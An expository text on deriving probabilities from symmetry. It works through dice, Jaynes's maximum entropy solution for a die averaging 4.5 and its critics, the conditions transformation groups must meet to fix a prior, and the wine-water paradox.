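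## What probabilities follow for a die when something is known about it?

The facts we decide are relevant to a die divide its faces into orbits, and faces in the same orbit have equal probabilities. All six probabilities add up to 1, so with k orbits we can choose the values for k − 1 of them, and these determine the last.

Rotations are the natural transformations to try for a solid die. A rotation is a symmetry if it moves the numbers but leaves the body of the die, including any hidden weight, exactly as it was. We must also know nothing about how the thrower holds the die, because a known starting position could distinguish the faces. The table assumes the usual numbering, in which opposite faces add up to 7.

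| What we know about the die | Rotations that are symmetries | Orbits | Free values |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain cube | 24 | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 0 |
| block with square ends, marked 1 and 6 | 8 | {1, 6}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 1 |
| block with three unequal sides | 4 | {1, 6}, {2, 5}, {3, 4} | 2 |
| cube with a weight under face 1 | 4 | {1}, {6}, {2, 3, 4, 5} | 2 |

### Cubes, blocks and weights

A cube has 24 rotations because any of its six faces can go on top, and the die can then be turned to four positions. A rotation can move any face to the position of any other, so each face has probability 1/6. Clara and David's proof swapped pairs of faces, and repeated swaps produce all 720 rearrangements. No rotation swaps only the 1 and the 2, because that would put the 2 opposite the 6. Someone who knows how the die is numbered therefore knows something that most of the 720 rearrangements would change,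 but she can still derive 1/6 from the rotations because they keep opposite faces opposite.

If she sees the thrower set the die down with the 6 on top and give it a weak push from an unknown side, only the four turns about the vertical axis leave her information unchanged. The 6 and the 1 therefore each form an orbit of their own. The die is still a perfect cube, but symmetry no longer determines her probabilities for those two faces.

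For the block with square ends, let t be the probability of each end, the 1 and the 6. Each of the other four faces then has probability (1 − 2t)/4. Invariance allows any t from 0 to 1/2. A long bar and a flat tile have the same symmetries, so symmetry doesn't determine whether t is above or below 1/6. We expect a tile to land on a square face and a bar to land on a long side, but that expectation comes from mechanics or experience.

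If all three sides of the block differ, the only symmetries apart from the identity are half turns about the three axes. A half turn about the axis through 1 and 6, for example, swaps 2 with 5 and 3 with 4. Opposite faces must therefore be equally probable, so the probabilities of 1, 2 and 3 add up to 1/2, but nothing else restricts them. On a block measuring 1 by 2 by 3 centimetres, making each probability proportional to the area of the face gives each of the largest faces 6/22, or about 0.27. Making it proportional to the square of the area gives 36/98, or about 0.37. Both assignments are invariant, so we need some other reason to choose between them.

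With a weight under face 1, the die's only remaining rotational symmetries are the quarter turns about the axis through 1 and 6. Turning the die over would move the weight, so 1 and 6 no longer share an orbit. Let a and b be the probabilities of 1 and 6, and let c be the probability of each of the four side faces, so that a + b + 4c = 1. Mechanics suggests that b is greater than a, because the heavy side tends to end up at the bottom, but an assignment with a greater than b would be just as invariant.

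### A weight under an unknown face

Now suppose we know that one of the faces has a weight under it, but not which one. We can turn the whole die, weight included, without changing anything we know. All six faces are again alike, so each has probability 1/6.

Knowing that a die is unfair breaks the symmetry between its faces only if we also know something about which faces it favors. *Indifferences and translation groups*, a set of course notes, omits this condition when it gives an unfair die as an example of broken symmetry. Without that further knowledge, we must still assign 1/6 to each face, as did the gambler who knew that some face came up half the time but not which one.

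The hidden weight matters after the first throw, as we can see by listing the 36 possible pairs of weighted face and uppermost face. The rotations divide these pairs into three orbits, according to whether the uppermost face is the weighted one, the one opposite it, or one of the four around the side. The orbits give the same a, b and c as before, two of which are free.

Suppose that a = 0.05, b = 0.35 and c = 0.15, and that the first throw is a six. Each position of the weight had a prior of 1/6, so by Bayes' theorem the weight is now under the 1 with probability 0.35, under the 6 with probability 0.05, and under each other face with probability 0.15. The probability of a second six is

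0.35 × 0.35 + 0.05 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.215.

The same calculation gives 0.125 for a one and 0.165 for each of the other four faces. A six on the first throw is evidence that the weight is under the 1, which makes another six more probable and a one less probable. Knowing which faces are opposite each other therefore changes the probabilities for the second throw, though it didn't for the first.

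### Why symmetry between faces does not make throws independent

An electronic die that displays a number at the press of a button has no opposite faces. Suppose a technician tells us that a fault makes one number come up twice as often as each of the others, but can't remember which. What we know then stays the same under all 720 rearrangements of the numbers.

The favored number has a chance of 2/7 and each of the others has a chance of 1/7, where "chance" means the proportion of results in a long series. Because of the symmetry, each number has probability 1/6 on the first press. If a 3 appears, Bayes' theorem raises the probability that 3 is the favored number from 1/6 to 2/7 and lowers that of each other number to 1/7. The probability that the next result is also a 3 is then

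2/7 × 2/7 + 5/7 × 1/7 = 9/49.

For any other number, such as 5, we get

1/7 × 2/7 + 6/7 × 1/7 = 8/49.

The two results are therefore not independent, since learning the first changes the probabilities for the second. This is consistent with the symmetry between the numbers. Any renaming of the numbers must apply to both results, because the same fault affects both. Renaming can turn the pair (3, 3) into (5, 5), or (3, 5) into (2, 6), but never (3, 3) into (3, 5). The 36 possible pairs thus form two orbits, one with the 6 doubles and one with the 30 pairs of different numbers.

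If each double has probability d and each other pair has probability e, then 6d + 30e = 1, which leaves one value free. For the faulty die, d is 1/6 × 9/49, or about 0.031, and e is 1/6 × 8/49, or about 0.027. If the throws are independent, d and e are both 1/36. The same symmetry allows any value of d from 0, for a die that never repeats its first result, to 1/6, for one that always does.

To derive independence, we would need to rename the numbers on the second throw alone. That would carry (3, 3) to (3, 5) and merge the two orbits. The toolmaker who has checked her die and trusts the throwing can accept this renaming as a symmetry, because it changes nothing she knows. Someone who suspects a lasting fault can't, because the fault would favor the same number on both throws, and the renaming would change that number on only one of them.

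Van Enk (2014), in *The Brandeis Dice Problem & Statistical Mechanics*, gives a general formula for how uncertainty about the die raises the probability of a repeat. If P is our probability for a face and σ is the standard deviation of our beliefs about its chance, the probability of getting that face twice is P² + σ². For the faulty die, P² is 1/36 and σ² is 5/1764, so the sum is 3/98, the value of d above. The excess over P² disappears only when σ is zero, meaning we are certain of the chance. If the bias could be anything, σ depends on how we spread our belief over the possible biases.

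### A die with an average of 4.5

In lectures at Brandeis University in 1962, Jaynes set a problem that symmetry can't solve. Someone has thrown a die very many times and reports only that the average was 4.5, instead of the 3.5 expected from a fair die. What probabilities should we give the six faces on the next throw?

Suppose, as Jaynes did, that the probabilities must themselves have an average of 4.5, which we get by multiplying each number by its probability and adding the results. The only rearrangement of the faces that preserves this condition for every assignment satisfying it is the identity, which leaves every face unchanged. Swapping 5 and 6 changes the average unless they are equally probable, and replacing each number by 7 minus that number turns an average of 4.5 into 2.5. Each face is therefore in its own orbit, so symmetry doesn't require any of the probabilities to be equal.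 Because the six probabilities must add to 1, only five are free, and the condition on the average reduces that to four. Many assignments still satisfy the condition, such as giving 4 and 5 a probability of 1/2 each, or giving 3 and 6 a probability of 1/2 each.

An average of 4.5 is still usable because it is what Jaynes in 1968 called testable information. Information is testable if, for any proposed assignment of probabilities, we can determine whether the assignment agrees with it. His example of untestable information was that someone named Jones was very pleased at the suggestion that some quantity might be greater than 100. This might be relevant if we respect Jones's judgment, but we can't check a prior against it.

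To choose among the assignments that agree with testable information, Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy. The entropy of an assignment is

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p₆ log p₆).

Entropy is zero when one face is certain and highest, at log 6, when all six are equally probable. In *Where do we stand on maximal entropy?*, Williamson (2024) explains that the maximum entropy principle is meant to choose the distribution that commits us least on matters the evidence leaves undecided.

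We can find the maximum by considering three consecutive faces, such as 2, 3 and 4. Suppose we take a tiny amount of probability, 2ε, away from 3 and give half of it to 2 and half to 4. The probabilities still add up to 1, and the average stays the same because 2 + 4 = 3 + 3. Raising a probability p by ε changes −p log p by about −ε(log p + 1), so the total entropy changes by about

ε(2 log p₃ − log p₂ − log p₄).

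At the maximum this must be zero, since otherwise we could raise the entropy by moving probability one way or the other. So p₃² = p₂p₄, which means that p₄/p₃ = p₃/p₂. The same argument works for any three consecutive faces, so each probability is a fixed multiple r of the one before it:

pₙ = p₁rⁿ⁻¹.

Only the value of r is still missing. For the average to be 4.5, the sum of (n − 4.5)rⁿ⁻¹ over the six faces must be zero. Doubling this to remove the fractions gives

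3r⁵ + r⁴ − r³ − 3r² − 5r − 7 = 0.

The only positive solution is r ≈ 1.449. The six powers from 1 to r⁵ then add up to about 18.40, so p₁ is 1/18.40, and multiplying repeatedly by r gives the other five:

| Face | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 |

If the average were 3.5, r would be 1 and every face would have probability 1/6. We get the same result if we know nothing about the average, since the entropy is then highest when all the probabilities are equal. Maximum entropy therefore includes the principle of insufficient reason as a special case, and it also depends on how we partition the outcomes. If we list only "six" and "not six", the entropy is highest when each has probability 1/2. We still need the symmetries of the die to justify starting with six equal faces.

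### Adding what we know about the cause

Jaynes's probabilities are meant for someone who knows the average but nothing else that distinguishes the faces. If we know why the average is high, we may need different probabilities. A lopsided shape like that of either block can't be the whole explanation for a high average. Opposite faces of these blocks are equally probable and their numbers add up to 7, so the average is 3.5 whatever the free values are.

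A weight under face 1 could explain an average of 4.5. By symmetry, the four side faces must then have equal probabilities, whereas Jaynes's values for them range from 0.079 to 0.240. If a and b are the probabilities of a 1 and a 6, the average is 3.5 + 2.5(b − a), so b must exceed a by 0.4. These conditions still allow a range of values, and maximising the entropy gives about 0.039 for a 1, 0.439 for a 6 and 0.131 for each of the other faces.

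Jaynes described such a situation with two observers, Mr. A and Mr. B, where Mr. B knows everything Mr. A knows and something more. Mr. B's maximum entropy can't be higher than Mr. A's, because fewer probability assignments fit what he knows. In our example, the maximum is 1.61 for Mr. A and 1.55 for Mr. B (using natural logarithms). If Mr. A watches a long series of throws and sees the four side faces come up equally often, he can conclude that his information was incomplete.

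Jaynes thought the principle was most useful when its predictions fail in this way. He gave the example of J. Willard Gibbs's method, which amounts to maximising entropy for a given average energy. Around 1900, it predicted the wrong heat capacities. Physicists eventually traced the error to classical mechanics, which lacked the constraint that energy comes in discrete levels. Although the principle can help us notice missing information, we can't be sure beforehand that its probabilities are accurate.

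### Why maximise this particular quantity?

Other measures of how spread out a distribution is lead to other probabilities. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) solves the same problem with "logical entropy", which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. For an average of 4.5, the solution is

pₙ = 1/6 + (n − 3.5)/17.5.

The probabilities now rise by equal steps, from 0.024 for a 1 to 0.310 for a 6. According to the work, this solution never has a larger variance than Jaynes's and is at least as close to the uniform distribution in Euclidean distance.

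But for an average of 5, the same method gives faces 1 and 2 a probability of zero. This is hard to justify, because a die can average 5 and still sometimes land on 1 or 2. Jaynes's method gives them probabilities of 0.0205 and 0.0385. Multiplying a positive number by r never yields zero, so his method gives a face zero probability only when the average makes that face impossible.

Jaynes's own defence rests on counting. A series of N throws has 6ᴺ possible sequences of results. If the faces come up m₁, m₂, … m₆ times, the number of sequences with those totals is

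W = N!/(m₁! m₂! … m₆!).

As N grows, (log W)/N approaches the entropy of the observed frequencies. Of all the sets of frequencies that give an average of 4.5, the one with the highest entropy can therefore arise in the most ways. Its advantage grows with N, and for 1,000 throws, the frequencies in Jaynes's solution can arise in roughly 10²⁷ times as many ways as those we found for the weighted die.

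This explains why entropy is special without appealing to intuitions about uncertainty. However, counting the sequences supports a conclusion about probabilities only if we also treat the sequences as equally probable, which means applying the principle of insufficient reason to whole series of throws.

### Past throws and the next one

If we treat all sequences as equally probable before hearing the average, we get the awkward result that the average doesn't change the probabilities for the next throw. Suppose the sequences include the next throw, and we learn that the first N throws had an average of 4.5. We then discard every sequence in which they didn't. In almost all of those that remain, the frequencies in the first N throws are close to Jaynes's values, so if we pick one of those throws at random, the probability that it was a six is about 0.347. But each remaining series of N throws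 can be followed by any of the six faces, and all six continuations are equally probable, so the probability of a six on the next throw is still 1/6.

A commenter in a discussion of *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates* on the forum LessWrong makes the same point about an experiment with two outcomes. If every sequence is equally probable, each outcome keeps its probability of 1/2 however much data we collect. Jaynes described a robot with this defect and called it poorly informed.

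Porta Mana (2017), in *Maximum-entropy from the probability calculus*, complains that writers rarely make clear whether they are asking about a further throw or about one of the throws already averaged. Symmetry and counting are enough to give probabilities for one of the averaged throws, but predicting a further throw also requires an assumption that lets us learn from past throws. He identifies two assumptions that lead to Jaynes's values when the number of throws is large.

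We could assume that the order of the throws doesn't matter and start with a density over the long-run frequencies that is roughly proportional to e^(LH), where H is the entropy of the frequencies and L is a large number that expresses how strongly we expect them to be nearly equal. If N is much greater than L, the data rule out every set of frequencies that doesn't have the observed average, and the density concentrates on the remaining set with the highest entropy. If L is much greater than N, our expectation of near equality outweighs the data, and the probabilities stay close to 1/6.

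The alternative is to assume that the average of the past throws is all we need for predicting the next one. By a theorem in statistics, our probabilities must then be a mixture of distributions of the form p₁rⁿ⁻¹, and a long series of throws singles out the one with the observed average. This is a strong assumption. If 1,000 throws produced 500 fours and 500 fives, the average would be 4.5, and we would have to give a six a probability of about 0.347 on the next throw, even though no six had come up. Porta Mana prefers the approach based on order and long-run frequencies.

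### What we assume when we use an observed average

Jaynes turned a fact about data, that past throws averaged 4.5, into a condition on someone's beliefs, that their probabilities for the next throw give an expected value of 4.5. Uffink (1996), in *The constraint rule of the maximum entropy principle*, calls this step the constraint rule. He argues that Jaynes's justification for it is unsatisfactory, and that other ways of turning data into constraints lead to very different probabilities. *On the relation between plausibility logic and the maximum-entropy principle* (2009), a numerical study of fifteen dice problems, also examines when and why it is reasonable to equate an average with an expectation.

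The rule requires that the die and the manner of throwing stay the same, and that the series be long enough for its average to be reliable. Cheeseman and Stutz, in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, note that the classic method treats the observed value as exact even though it comes from a finite sample. If a die had Jaynes's probabilities, the average of 100 throws would typically miss 4.5 by about 0.15, and the average of 10,000 throws by about 0.015. Jaynes avoided most of this difficulty by specifying a very large number of throws.

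But a long series doesn't justify using the average alone. The person who calculated it must have seen the individual results, or at least their total. *The Art of Probability Assignment* (2012) points out that ten measurements also contain information about their spread, so someone who has all ten and uses only their average is discarding evidence. In Jaynes's problem we receive only the average, so we aren't discarding anything ourselves, though we might wonder why the thrower chose to report that number.

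Caticha (2012), in *Entropic Inference*, accepts the maximum entropy method but thinks people often misuse it by imposing an average as a constraint just because they know its value. Anyone with the results of a series of throws can calculate the average of their squares or cubes as well as their ordinary average. Each would give a different constraint, and the data don't show which one to impose. He holds that we need separate knowledge that a certain average captures what is relevant to the problem. In physics, for example, thermal equilibrium singles out the average energy. For a die, our only reason to single out the average number of spots is that somebody told us its value.

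Caticha also uses a three-sided die to show what happens when we forget this. If we know nothing that distinguishes its faces, each has probability 1/3. But someone might reason that the die must have some long-run average between 1 and 3, apply maximum entropy to each possible average, and then average the resulting probabilities. Maximum entropy gives the face marked 2 a probability of 1/3 if the long-run average is 2, and less otherwise (0.27 if the average is 2.5, for example). So unless she is certain that the average is 2, she will give the 2 a probability below 1/3, although she had no reason to think it less likely than the 1 or the 3.

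The mistake was to treat the average as relevant without a reason. Suppose we rename the faces so that 1 becomes 2, 2 becomes 3 and 3 becomes 1. If we use the average of the new numbers, the same reasoning lowers the probability of the face originally marked 1. Choosing one numbering breaks the symmetry between the faces, even if we never learn the average.

### Using Bayes' theorem instead

We can avoid the constraint rule by treating the reported average as data. We start with a prior density over the six unknown chances and use Bayes' theorem to update it on the report. Van Enk says that Uffink and the philosopher Brian Skyrms both considered this more natural than imposing a constraint. For a very long series of rolls, the update leaves only combinations of chances for which the expected roll is 4.5, and the prior determines how much weight each one gets.

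van Enk calculated the result for a prior that is flat over all combinations of chances:

| Face | Maximum entropy | Bayes' theorem with a flat prior | Standard deviation of the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.078 | 0.062 |
| 3 | 0.114 | 0.103 | 0.083 |
| 4 | 0.165 | 0.153 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.240 | 0.262 | 0.146 |
| 6 | 0.347 | 0.342 | 0.196 |

The last column applies to the Bayesian solution and measures how uncertain we remain about each chance. Van Enk thinks these uncertainties are so large that it is rather futile to argue about whether 0.347 or 0.342 is the more reasonable probability for a six. That seems right if we want to estimate how often sixes will come up. But for a bet on a single throw, as he also says, only the probability matters, so the two methods give slightly different odds. The standard deviation matters when we bet on two throws.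 By van Enk's formula, the probability of two sixes in a row is 0.342² + 0.196², or about 0.155, compared with 0.117 if we just squared 0.342. Jaynes conceded that his solution applied only to a single throw and couldn't give the probabilities for pairs.

Van Enk also applied maximum entropy to our beliefs about the chances of each face, instead of to the faces. With the same average of 4.5, this gives a probability of 0.068 for a 1 and 0.380 for a 6. So even if we accept the constraint and maximise entropy, the answer depends on which set of possibilities we maximise it over.

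The methods disagree even when the reported average is exactly 3.5. Maximum entropy gives 1/6 to every face, while Bayes' theorem with the flat prior gives 0.141 each to 1 and 6, 0.166 each to 2 and 5, and 0.193 each to 3 and 4. An average of 3.5 rules out most of the possible biases, and averaging over the rest favors the middle numbers. Replacing each number n by 7 − n is a symmetry here because it leaves an average of 3.5 unchanged. The orbits are {1, 6}, {2, 5} and {3, 4}, as they were for the block with three unequal sides. Both solutions give equal probabilities within each orbit, so invariance under this transformation can't decide between them.

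## What conditions must the transformations satisfy?

The die that averaged 3.5 had too few symmetries to single out one prior. Other problems seem to have so many symmetries that no probability distribution is invariant under all of them. Jaynes's method gives exactly one prior only if each transformation, and the set as a whole, meets certain conditions.

### Each transformation must be reversible and respect structure

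If two problems are equivalent, every possibility in one must have exactly one counterpart in the other, so a transformation between them has to be reversible. In the Sirius example, the function that sends both "planets without life" and "no planets" to "no life" isn't reversible, because we can't tell from "no life" which of the two we started from. No reversible function can map a list of three possibilities to a list of two, so consistency doesn't require us to treat the two lists as the same problem.

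Infinite sets have many reversible transformations, and most of them scramble relations that matter. Jaeger (2003), in *A Representation Theorem and Applications to Measure Selection and Noninformative Priors*, calls it a "sticky question" which of them we should count as natural. Jaeger answers it for shares of a total, such as the shares of buses, cars and bicycles on a road. A transformation must keep a share of zero at zero, and it must turn any mixture of two sets of shares into a mixture of the two transformed sets. The shares for a whole week, for example, are a mixture of the weekday and weekend shares. With three or more categories, the only transformations that meet both requirements multiply each share by its own positive constant and then divide by the new total.

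Jaeger imagines that some assistants count vehicles while others count the people in or on them. If buses carry 10 people on average, cars 1.5 and bicycles 1.01, then equal shares of the vehicles become shares of 0.80, 0.12 and 0.08 of the people. Switching between the two counts is a permitted transformation. Squaring each share and dividing by the sum of the squares is also reversible and keeps zeros at zero, but it doesn't preserve mixtures.

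### It must leave everything we know unchanged

Two observers must assign the same probabilities only if they have the same information. Swanson (2024), in *The Principles of Probability*, turns this into a formal rule. We write down what we know as sentences in a logical language that has names for objects and properties. A permutation exchanges some of these names throughout, always replacing a name with another of the same kind. If the new sentences are logically equivalent to the old ones, every statement must have the same probability as the statement we get by exchanging its names in the same way. Swanson models the rule on deductive logic, where renaming the symbols throughout a valid proof always gives another valid proof.

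Suppose we know only that a coin has two different sides and will land on one of them. Exchanging the names of the sides doesn't change this knowledge, so each side has probability 1/2. For Keynes's unseen book, the language needs one name for the book and one for the property red. Since "not red" is a compound expression and not a name, there is no second property to exchange with red. The rule therefore allows any probability that the book is red.

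The rule also determines little in the urn example that Carnap used against Keynes, in which each of two balls is black or white. We can exchange the balls or the colors, so two black balls are as probable as two white ones, and the two mixed sequences are equally probable. But no exchange turns a matching pair into a mixed one, so the rule doesn't fix their relative probabilities. It allows Keynes's assignment of 1/4 to each sequence, but also the rival assignment of 1/3 to each matching pair and 1/6 to each mixed sequence. With three balls and at least one of each color, however, exchanging the colors turns one white ball into two, so all six arrangements must each have probability 1/6.

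The rule is exact, but it can be applied only after someone has judged which facts are relevant, because a fact that seems irrelevant can break a symmetry. If a trial must end in either success or failure, and we know nothing else, each has probability 1/2. When Swanson adds the sentence that success is good, exchanging "success" and "failure" changes what we know, and any probability of success becomes acceptable. Most people would object that whether an outcome is good has no bearing on whether it happens. Swanson accepts this belief but requires us to state it as a further assumption. Once we add that success in the trial is independent of success being good, the probability is 1/2 again.

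The same condition gives different results for two similar problems. Suppose c is a number between 0 and 1. We know a lot about individual numbers, such as that multiplying by 1 changes nothing and multiplying by 0 gives 0. No two of them are interchangeable, and Swanson proves that every distribution for c obeys the rule. If c is instead a point on a rod whose ends we can't tell apart, we can exchange the ends. The two outer thirds of the rod must then have equal probability, but the middle third can have any probability. The midpoint of the rod differs from a point a third of the way along, so symmetry doesn't require a uniform density even here.

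### Together they must form a group

The symmetries of a problem form a group because every problem is the same as itself, sameness holds in both directions, and two problems that are both the same as a third are the same as each other.

If a set of transformations isn't a group, adding the missing members never rules out a prior, because a prior that two transformations leave unchanged also stays unchanged when we perform one after the other or undo either of them. But the additions can reveal further symmetries that we are committed to. Norton gives an example with two reflections of the number line, one replacing x with −x and the other replacing x with −1 − x. Performing the first and then the second gives −1 − (−x) = x − 1, a shift by one unit. Repeating or reversing this shift can move the line by any whole number of units, so anyone who accepts the two reflections as symmetries has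 to accept all of these shifts too.

Equivalence may hold for each small step but not for many steps together. Jaynes admitted in 1968 that moving the origin from St. Louis to the Andromeda nebula doesn't turn any earthly problem into an equivalent one. Moving it by a metre might, but enough of those moves would move it to Andromeda, so the acceptable shifts are not, strictly speaking, a group. Jaynes thought that his argument still held within the range over which we are ignorant. That seems right if each shift in this range leaves our knowledge unchanged, but small differences can add up. If each shift by a metre changes the probability of an interval by 0.1%, ten thousand of them can change it by a factor of about 22,000.

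### The group must be large enough to leave only one prior

On a finite list, a transitive group leaves only one invariant prior. The same is true for a pointer that can stop anywhere on a circle, if every rotation is a symmetry. Any arc can be rotated onto any other arc of the same length, so arcs of equal length must have equal probability. If we cut the circle into n equal arcs, each must have probability 1/n. This holds for every n, so the density must be uniform.

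For a continuous quantity, transitivity (being able to carry any point to any other) isn't quite enough to determine the prior. Suppose a point lies somewhere on a line one metre long. The transformations that exchange two points and leave the others in place can carry any point to any other, but every density is invariant under them, because moving two points doesn't change the probability of any interval. These exchanges separate points from their neighbors, whereas rotations and the other continuous groups that statisticians normally use move neighboring points together. For those groups, transitivity does leave at most one invariant probability distribution.

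In 1968 Jaynes offered a quicker test based on counting parameters. He wrote that the group determines the form of the prior uniquely if it has as many independent parameters as the statistical problem, and only partially if it has fewer. With as many parameters, he reasoned, the group has, in effect, a single orbit.

Counting orbits is safer than counting parameters, because a group can have as many parameters as the problem has unknowns and still not determine the prior. Suppose an unknown x could be any real number, and that multiplying it by any positive number a gives an equivalent problem. The group has one parameter, a, and the problem has one unknown, x. But multiplying by a positive number never changes the sign of x, so there are three orbits: the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers. The intervals from 1 to 2, from 2 to 4 and from 4 to 8 must all have the same weight,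 which a curve of the form B/x achieves. The negative numbers similarly need a curve of the form A/|x|, but these multiplications don't determine the ratio of A to B. (Both curves have infinite area, so the priors are improper.) If exchanging x and −x is also a symmetry, A must equal B, even though this exchange doesn't add a parameter to the group.

### The group must be small enough for a prior to exist

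A finite group always has at least one invariant prior. We can start from any prior P and average it over the group. If g₁, g₂, … gₙ are the transformations and gA is the event to which g carries the event A, the average is

[P(g₁A) + P(g₂A) + … + P(gₙA)]/n.

If we first transform A by a member of the group, the average has the same n terms in a different order, so it is invariant.

The block with square ends marked 1 and 6 has eight rotations. If a prior gives probability 1/2 to the 1 and 1/10 to each other face, averaging it over these rotations gives 0.3 to each end and 0.1 to each of the other four faces. If the prior instead gives 1/2 to the 2 and 1/10 to each other face, averaging gives 0.1 to each end and 0.2 to each of the other faces. Both results are invariant under the rotations, and they can differ because the group has two orbits, the two ends and the four other faces. Averaging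 any prior over the 24 rotations of a cube gives 1/6 to each face.

Averaging also works for the rotations of a circle. There are infinitely many, but their angles run only from 0 to 360 degrees, so we can give equal ranges of angle equal weight and the weights still total 1. Mathematicians call such groups compact, which roughly means that the transformations lie within a limited range that includes its endpoints. Every compact group of this kind has an invariant prior. Some groups that aren't compact also have one, such as the turns through whole numbers of radians. There are infinitely many of these, because repeating a one-radian turn never brings the pointer back exactly to its starting point, but the uniform density is invariant under them all.

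No prior over the integers is invariant under all shifts. A shift can carry any integer to any other, so every integer would need the same probability p. If p were positive, the probabilities of enough integers would add up to more than 1, and if p were zero, the probabilities of all the integers would add up to 0. The argument relies on adding up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities, which standard probability theory allows. It also rules out a uniform distribution over the whole real line, because we can cut the line into infinitely many intervals of length 1.

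According to *The marginalization paradox and the formal Bayes' law* (2007), many of the symmetries that interest statisticians, including changes of scale, form noncompact groups. On the positive numbers, no probability distribution is invariant even under doubling, because infinitely many intervals, such as 1 to 2 and 2 to 4, would need equal probabilities, which cannot sum to 1. On the whole real line, one distribution is invariant under every stretch, but it hardly describes ignorance, because it makes x certain to be zero, the only point that stretching doesn't move.

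Statisticians often respond by accepting a prior with an infinite total, but sometimes even that isn't possible. Suppose that both shifts and stretches of the line are symmetries. Shifts require the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 to have the same weight, so the interval from 0 to 2 must have twice the weight of the interval from 0 to 1. But doubling stretches the interval from 0 to 1 into the interval from 0 to 2, so these two must also have the same weight. No finite weight above zero can satisfy both conditions.

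### Wine and water

The statistician Richard von Mises invented a problem about wine and water that tests for both kinds of failure. In the version that Jaynes gave in 1973, we know only that a mixture is at least half wine, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The fraction of wine lies between 1/2 and 1, so if it has a uniform density, the answer is 1/2. But we could instead assign a uniform density to the ratio of water to wine, which lies between 0 and 1. A mixture that is three-quarters wine has a ratio of 1/3, so the answer would then be 1/3.

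In von Mises's own version, quoted in *Probabilities as Measures of Information*, the ratio of water to wine is between 1 and 2. A uniform density for this ratio gives a probability of 1/2 that the ratio is at most 3/2. The ratio of wine to water is between 1/2 and 1, and a uniform density for that ratio gives the same event a probability of 2/3.

We cannot exchange the two liquids in either version, because we know which one makes up at least half of the mixture. Norton removes this difference by letting the ratio x of water to wine lie between 1/2 and 2. The ratio of wine to water, x′ = 1/x, then also lies between 1/2 and 2. If we exchange the words "water" and "wine", the description of the problem stays the same.

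A uniform density for x is not invariant under this exchange. It gives a probability of 1/3 that there is less water than wine, since the range from 1/2 to 1 is a third of the whole range. After the exchange, the same density must give a probability of 1/3 that there is less wine than water. One of these events must happen unless the amounts are exactly equal, but their probabilities add up to only 2/3. The symmetry rules out a uniform density for either ratio, so we can't save the principle of insufficient reason by choosing which ratio to apply it to.

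The two-step method shows which densities remain. The transformation equation is p′(x′) = p(x)|dx/dx′|, and the symmetry equation says that p′ and p are the same function. Since x = 1/x′, the Jacobian |dx/dx′| is x², and we get

p(1/x) = x²p(x).

One solution is K/x, where K = 1/ln 4 (about 0.72) so that the total probability is 1. This density makes the logarithm of the ratio uniformly distributed. Norton points out that there are infinitely many others. We can choose any density for ratios from 1 to 2, and the equation then fixes the density for ratios from 1/2 to 1. We then rescale the whole curve so that its area is 1.

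| Density for the ratio x | Quantity with a uniform density | Invariant? | Probability that x is between 1 and 3/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(x ln 4) | logarithm of the ratio | yes | 0.292 |
| 3/(1 + x)² | fraction of water | yes | 0.300 |
| 2/3 | ratio of water to wine | no | 0.333 |

The fraction of water gives an invariant density because the fractions of water and wine add up to 1, so if one has a uniform density, the other does too. *Probabilities as Measures of Information* also uses these fractions, measured by volume, but does not present this as a solution to von Mises's problem, because von Mises never specified how to measure the amounts. Even if we use volume, symmetry doesn't favor the fraction over the logarithm. The group contains only the identity and the exchange of the liquids, so each orbit consists of a ratio and its reciprocal, or of the ratio 1 alone. The probability in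 the last column can be anything from 0 to 1/2.

### Norton's stricter test

Norton considers the exchange of wine and water a more secure symmetry than many that other writers have used. He proposes that the two descriptions must cover exactly the same physical possibilities and that relabelling the terms of either one must turn it into the other. The relabelling must also be self-inverting, meaning that doing it twice restores the original description. Any feature of one description then has a match in the other, so we cannot point to a reason for treating them differently.

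Jaynes's argument about units fails this test. He imagined two observers who use different units and are both completely ignorant of some quantity, and concluded that they must use the same function as their prior. Norton objects that if one observer measures a time in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first number will be a sixtieth of the second. Exchanging the two numbers changes this knowledge. The change may not be enough to overturn Jaynes's conclusion, but then the conclusion depends on a judgment of plausibility.

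Equivalence doesn't seem to require a transformation to be its own inverse. Suppose we know that a wheel has three equal sectors numbered 1, 2 and 3 in clockwise order. Exchanging any two numbers would reverse the order, so the only symmetries are the three rotations. A third of a turn doesn't undo itself, because it takes three to get back to the start. But if we know nothing else that distinguishes the sectors, the rotations give us as good a reason to assign 1/3 to each sector as exchanging the sides of a coin gives us to assign 1/2 to each side.

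The requirement also excludes less than it seems to. Norton allows transformations built from self-inverting ones, such as the shift by one unit. We can build Jaynes's change of units in the same way, using two self-inverting steps. If we replace a time t with 1/t, and then replace the result with 60 divided by it, we get 60t. Whether the change of units is allowed then depends on whether a time and its reciprocal play the same part in everything we know, which is a matter for Norton's first requirement.

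### Two symmetries that leave no prior

Norton's most damaging example uses only self-inverting transformations. Suppose all we know about a quantity x is that it lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by

h₁(x) = 1 − x or h₂(x) = 1 − √(2x − x²).

Each of these falls from 1 to 0 as x rises from 0 to 1, and applying either one twice returns the original x. The graph of h₁ is a straight line, and the graph of h₂ is an arc of a circle that lies below that line between the endpoints.

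Suppose that a prior is invariant under h₁, and choose any number X between 0 and 1. Since h₁ reverses the order, x is below X exactly when h₁(x) is above h₁(X). By invariance, h₁(x) has the same distribution as x, so the probability that x is below X equals the probability that x is above h₁(X). The same reasoning works for h₂. If the prior is invariant under both,

P(x > h₁(X)) = P(x > h₂(X)),

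and x has probability 0 of lying between h₂(X) and h₁(X).

For X = 1/2, these numbers are about 0.134 and 0.5, so x can't lie between them. Other choices of X rule out the ranges from 0.5 to 0.866, from 0.866 to 0.991, from 0.009 to 0.134, and so on. Together, these ranges cover everything between 0 and 1, so the total probability would be 0 instead of 1. Therefore, no prior is invariant under both transformations.

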